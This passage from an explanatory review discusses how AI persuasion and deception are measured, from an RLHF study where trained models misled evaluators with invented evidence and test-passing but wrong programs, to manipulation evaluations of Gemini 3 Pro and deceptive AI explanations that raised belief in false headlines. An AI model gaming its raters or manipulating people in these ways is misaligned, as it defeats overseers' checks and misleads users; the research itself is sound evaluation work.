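| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. The evaluators put in as much effort as before, but most of them made more errors. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests. The evaluators judged whether the outputs were correct, so the results don't show that any model intended to mislead.

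Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The program that scored the answers did not receive the passages. The model could therefore learn to sound right while having little chance to learn to answer correctly. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that limited information was a deliberate and realistic part of the design, although Wen's paper does not mention it.

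With full passages and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. This is good evidence that the original setup exaggerated the problem, but the replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. With the passages cut again, the newer model's accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall, so the change of model or prompting also mattered.

The criticism concerns why the trained models became more misleading. It does not affect the finding that the same kind of evaluators, under the same time limits, caught far fewer errors from one model than from another. They caught 70% of wrong programs from the first model but 52% from the second. If researchers had used the 70% rate to correct the second model's results, they would have estimated only 74 wrong programs for every 100 that existed, even if the evaluators had raised no false alarms.

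Raters' hit rate can fall even when training makes a model better. Suppose that raters would catch 70 of a model's 100 errors and miss 30. Training penalizes only the errors they catch and removes half of them. The model now makes 65 errors, of which raters catch 35, so their hit rate has fallen from 70% to 54% although their skill is the same. A correction based on the old hit rate would estimate 50 errors. The more training relies on raters' approval, the larger the share of remaining errors that raters will miss.

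Researchers therefore need new calibration items from each model after each round of training, with answers from a source that the training did not reward. Wen and colleagues used the consensus of people who had unlimited time to read the passages, and full test suites for the programs. Items from a model deliberately trained to misbehave are a poor substitute. A detection method that had been almost perfect at finding flawed code from such a model did little better than guessing when Wen and colleagues adapted it for their own RLHF-trained model.

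## Measuring persuasion by ratings or by changed beliefs

Raters who approve a wrong answer from a model trained for approval have misjudged the facts. Studies of AI persuasion often ask raters something else, namely how convincing they find an argument. Their answers measure perceived persuasiveness. The persuasive effect is how far the argument changes beliefs or behavior, and researchers estimate it by randomly assigning people to receive the argument or not:

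persuasive effect = average belief after the argument − average belief in the control group

A rater can correctly judge an argument's quality but misjudge how much it changes beliefs, or vice versa. An argument may earn high ratings because nearly everyone already agrees with it, which leaves few people to persuade. A dull list of facts may earn poor ratings and still move readers from 50 to 55 on a 100-point scale of agreement. Readers can't reliably notice a change that small in themselves, let alone predict it in strangers, because they don't know what they would have thought without the argument.

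Raters also have different audiences in mind. In *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2008), most people reported thinking of more than one person or group when they judged a message. The audiences they considered varied from message to message, and the more audiences they considered, the higher their ratings.

### Picking the more persuasive message

In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages with both ratings and measured effects from earlier studies. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 66%, so ratings may help a little but do not reliably predict which message is more effective.

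Errors in the experiments could explain part of this poor result, because most messages differ little in their effects. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, found a typical difference between two kinds of message of about 0.2 standard deviations, or a correlation of about 0.10. With 50 readers per message, an experiment would identify the more persuasive message only 84% of the time. If this were true of all 151 comparisons, even perfect ratings would match the experiments in only 84% of pairs. The observed 58% would then mean the ratings were right 62% of the time, which is still poor.

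The main evidence for using ratings is *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results that found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes. This correlation means that people who rate a message highly tend to agree with it, but it doesn't show that messages with higher ratings persuade more.

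| Readers | Rating of message A | Change after A | Rating of message B | Change after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive | 80 | 10 points | 70 | 14 points |
| Resistant | 40 | 2 points | 30 | 6 points |
| Average | 60 | 6 points | 50 | 10 points |

The correlation between ratings and changes across the four groups is 0.76, even though message A gets the better ratings and message B has the larger effect. Ratings can also correlate positively with attitudes when a message persuades nobody, because people who already agreed with it will rate it more highly. O'Keefe ranked the messages within each of 35 studies by rating and by effect, and the average correlation between the two rankings was about −0.05.

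Hiring experts doesn't seem to solve the problem. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked professionals from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organizations to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the professionals predicted no better than members of the public. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that neither group did much better than chance.

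Many campaigns now run experiments instead. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 of them, which tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people, or roughly 800 per advertisement. Such large samples are necessary because a researcher needs about 390 readers per message to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two messages. Ratings cost much less to collect, which helps explain why people still use them.

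### Tests by AI developers

AI companies have used both kinds of measure. In OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, named after a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, human raters scored how persuasive arguments were. Anthropic's 2024 study, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, measured how far people agreed with a claim before and after they read an argument for it. A high score on OpenAI's test shows that raters judged a model's arguments persuasive, but given O'Keefe's results, it is weak evidence that those arguments would change more minds than others.

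Google DeepMind now measures both beliefs and choices about money. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. They either discussed the topic with the model for at least five turns or read information cards. Afterwards they rated the belief again and decided whether to commit to an action in principle and whether to commit money.

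Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal in both chat conditions. In one, they instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they did not mention such tactics and told it not to deceive or invent facts. The model could change beliefs and behavior, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. Counting tactics in a transcript is therefore not a substitute for measuring changes in the listener's beliefs and behavior. The researchers call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may also have contributed to it.

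King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that the model was least effective on health and that success in one domain did not predict success in another. Results from one topic may therefore not apply to others. As part of its safety policy, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold in September 2025 for models with powerful manipulative abilities, and it used these tests to assess Gemini 3 Pro.

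Other tests measure only whether a model will try to persuade. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for harmful positions, for example on radicalization. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never complied on extreme topics, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. These results show how well each company's safeguards work, not how many people the arguments would convince.

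### Political conversations with AI

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

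The average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and the advantage was 52% for GPT-4.5. Models prompted to supply facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models prompted only to be as persuasive as possible.

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and it rated 81% as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The prompt that made the models most persuasive also made the strongest persuaders less accurate.

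| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

This does not show that the false claims caused the persuasion. Models that made more claims were more persuasive, and once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones made no clear difference. In their most direct test, they told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and its persuasive effect did not change significantly. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test had little chance of showing whether falsehoods persuade.

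The combination of greater persuasiveness and more false claims is worrying for someone assessing risk, even if the false claims are a side effect. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 factual claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

### How much effects differ between studies

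Comparisons between AI and human persuaders have produced mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI persuaded about as well as people did, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09).

Chance could explain about a quarter of the variation between the 12 estimates. No single feature accounted for the rest, but a model combining three features explained 82% of the differences between studies.

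| Feature | Difference in AI's advantage over humans, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Single message instead of a conversation | −0.49 |
| Politics instead of health | −0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 or 3.7 instead of GPT-4 | −0.24 |
| GPT-3 or 3.5 instead of GPT-4 | +0.22 |

Hölbling and colleagues warn that this statistical model may fit the data too closely, since it estimates six numbers from 12 results. Among the single-message studies, GPT-4 appears only in the health domain, so GPT-3's apparent advantage comes from comparing the two models' health messages. Both GPT-3 estimates for health messages are ratings of effectiveness, whereas the GPT-4 estimates measure support for a policy and intentions to act. GPT-3 may therefore look more persuasive only because researchers measured it by ratings.

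The large figure for conversations depends on the same ratings. The table's coefficients and the model's baseline imply that GPT-4 had an advantage over humans of 0.22 in political conversations and −0.05 in single health messages, a gap of 0.27. The model's adjustment for politics as a harder subject than health widens the gap to 0.49, and that adjustment comes mainly from GPT-3's well-rated health messages. No study in the sample tested a conversation about health. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments are better evidence that conversation helps, because they randomly assigned people to a conversation or a single message.

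The meta-analysis covers studies published up to May 2025, and a later result is much more favorable to AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, in conversations with 6,923 people. AI was more persuasive than every group, but it wrote 294 words per reply compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited AI to replies of human length and speed, it tied with coached debaters. An average over studies with different time limits, models and opponents therefore doesn't predict how persuasive a particular system will be.

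### Movement towards a false belief

A change in support for a policy is not by itself evidence of deception, because a policy is neither true nor false and the arguments for it may have been honest. A test of deceptive persuasion needs a claim known to be true or false, and should measure both how far people's beliefs move and whether they move towards the wrong answer or away from it. In the next table, readers rate their belief in a false claim on a 100-point scale.

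| What readers do | Average size of change | Average movement towards the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| All become 10 points more convinced | 10 | +10 |
| All become 10 points less convinced | 10 | −10 |
| Half move 10 points each way | 10 | 0 |

If a study measures only the size of belief changes and ignores their direction, a successful lie, a successful correction and random fluctuation look the same. People rarely give exactly the same rating twice, even without any persuasion. If the differences between their two ratings had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 points, the average size of change would be 16 points. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative conversations with 1,035 people, reports an average shift of about that size, ignoring direction. That figure alone doesn't show whether the conversations moved people in the intended direction.

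Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, measured belief in headlines known to be true or false. In the news part of the experiment, 589 Americans each rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw an AI verdict and could revise their rating. On average, half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "this is true" or "this is false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

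| Effect on belief, on the 1-to-5 scale | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive verdict without an explanation | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Additional effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Both effects are in the harmful direction, which is stronger evidence of deceptive persuasion than any rating of how convincing the explanations sounded. Explanations were less effective when their logic did not support the verdict. Deceptive explanations increased belief in a false headline slightly more among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about it.

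The size of these effects is less certain. The regression compares deceptive verdicts with honest ones, so the 0.71 is probably the gap between people told that a false headline was true and people told that it was false. An honest verdict would have lowered belief, so the rise compared with no verdict may be smaller. The analysis also treated every rating as independent, although the ratings came from 589 people and only 28 headlines, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

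Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, but they base this on the size of the belief change and ignore its direction. Suppose a reader already doubts a false headline and rates it 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. An honest explanation can lower that rating by at most one point, while a deceptive one can raise it by three. Deceptive explanations would then produce larger changes even if both kinds were equally good. The version published in 2025 has a more careful title, which says that deceptive explanations lead people to change their beliefs "more often".

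Few people who have been successfully deceived by an AI can report it, so asking people whether an AI misled them can miss the deception. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, just as they did from accurate ones.

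### Weaknesses of belief measures

The size of a persuasive effect depends on the control group. The first of the 2026 experiments had several control groups, so the same AI conversations produce four different estimates of the effect.

| Comparison group | Effect of talking to AI |
|---|---|
| People who had a neutral chat with a chatbot | About 13 points |
| People who talked to a randomly recruited layperson | 8.2 points |
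| People who talked to a winner of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| People who talked to an elite debater | 4.6 points |

Comparing AI persuasion with a neutral chat measures its total effect, while comparing it with human persuaders measures what AI would add if it replaced them. Akbulut and colleagues' control group read information cards that favored one side, so their results measure what the conversation added to one-sided reading. Isolating the effect of deception requires a control group that talks to an honest AI arguing for the same conclusion at the same length. It may be impossible to argue honestly for a false claim, in which case a neutral chat is the clearest baseline.

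Participants may also claim to have changed their minds just to please the researchers. Using a control group that has a neutral chat doesn't remove this problem, because only the people who heard an argument know which answer the researchers want. Comparing two persuaders is safer because both groups feel some pressure to agree, although a more insistent persuader may create more pressure.

Follow-up surveys help to check whether participants changed their beliefs or only agreed out of politeness. Five to ten months after the 2026 experiments, 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect which lasts for months is hard to explain as an attempt to please. That is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained, but the other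 11 could have been either real persuasion that faded or polite agreement that ended with the session.

The length of the follow-up also changes the conclusion. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, which seems durable, but only about 14% remained at the longer follow-up in 2026. *The Hidden Puppet Master* acknowledges that it measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation. The right interval depends on the harm being studied, because a scam needs to work for only a few minutes, while a campaign months before an election has to have a lasting effect.

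Asking people to give up money is a stricter test than asking for an opinion. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and talking to a professional canvasser by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The stakes were very low, so the result may not carry over to large gifts or votes.

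It is unclear how well attitudes can stand in for behavior. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared results from 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behavior. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behavior were uncorrelated, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at prompting political action. A study that aims to predict behavior should therefore measure at least one action directly.

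### What ratings are useful for

Ratings can help explain an effect that an experiment has already established. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted AI's replies to human length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well they felt understood fell about half as much. This supports the idea that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information rather than by being pleasant. It also shows that ratings can correctly indicate which of two systems is more persuasive when the systems differ greatly.

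Ratings directly measure people's impressions. A company may want to know whether customers find a chatbot pushy, or a researcher whether readers notice that an article is one-sided. Ratings can also reveal who is already sympathetic to a message, and a few readers can quickly identify confusing or offensive arguments before a larger test. Finding out which of two competent arguments is more persuasive requires an experiment. If O'Keefe's figure applied, and the higher-rated argument were more persuasive 58% of the time, a team that always discarded the lower-rated argument would discard the more persuasive one 42% of the time.
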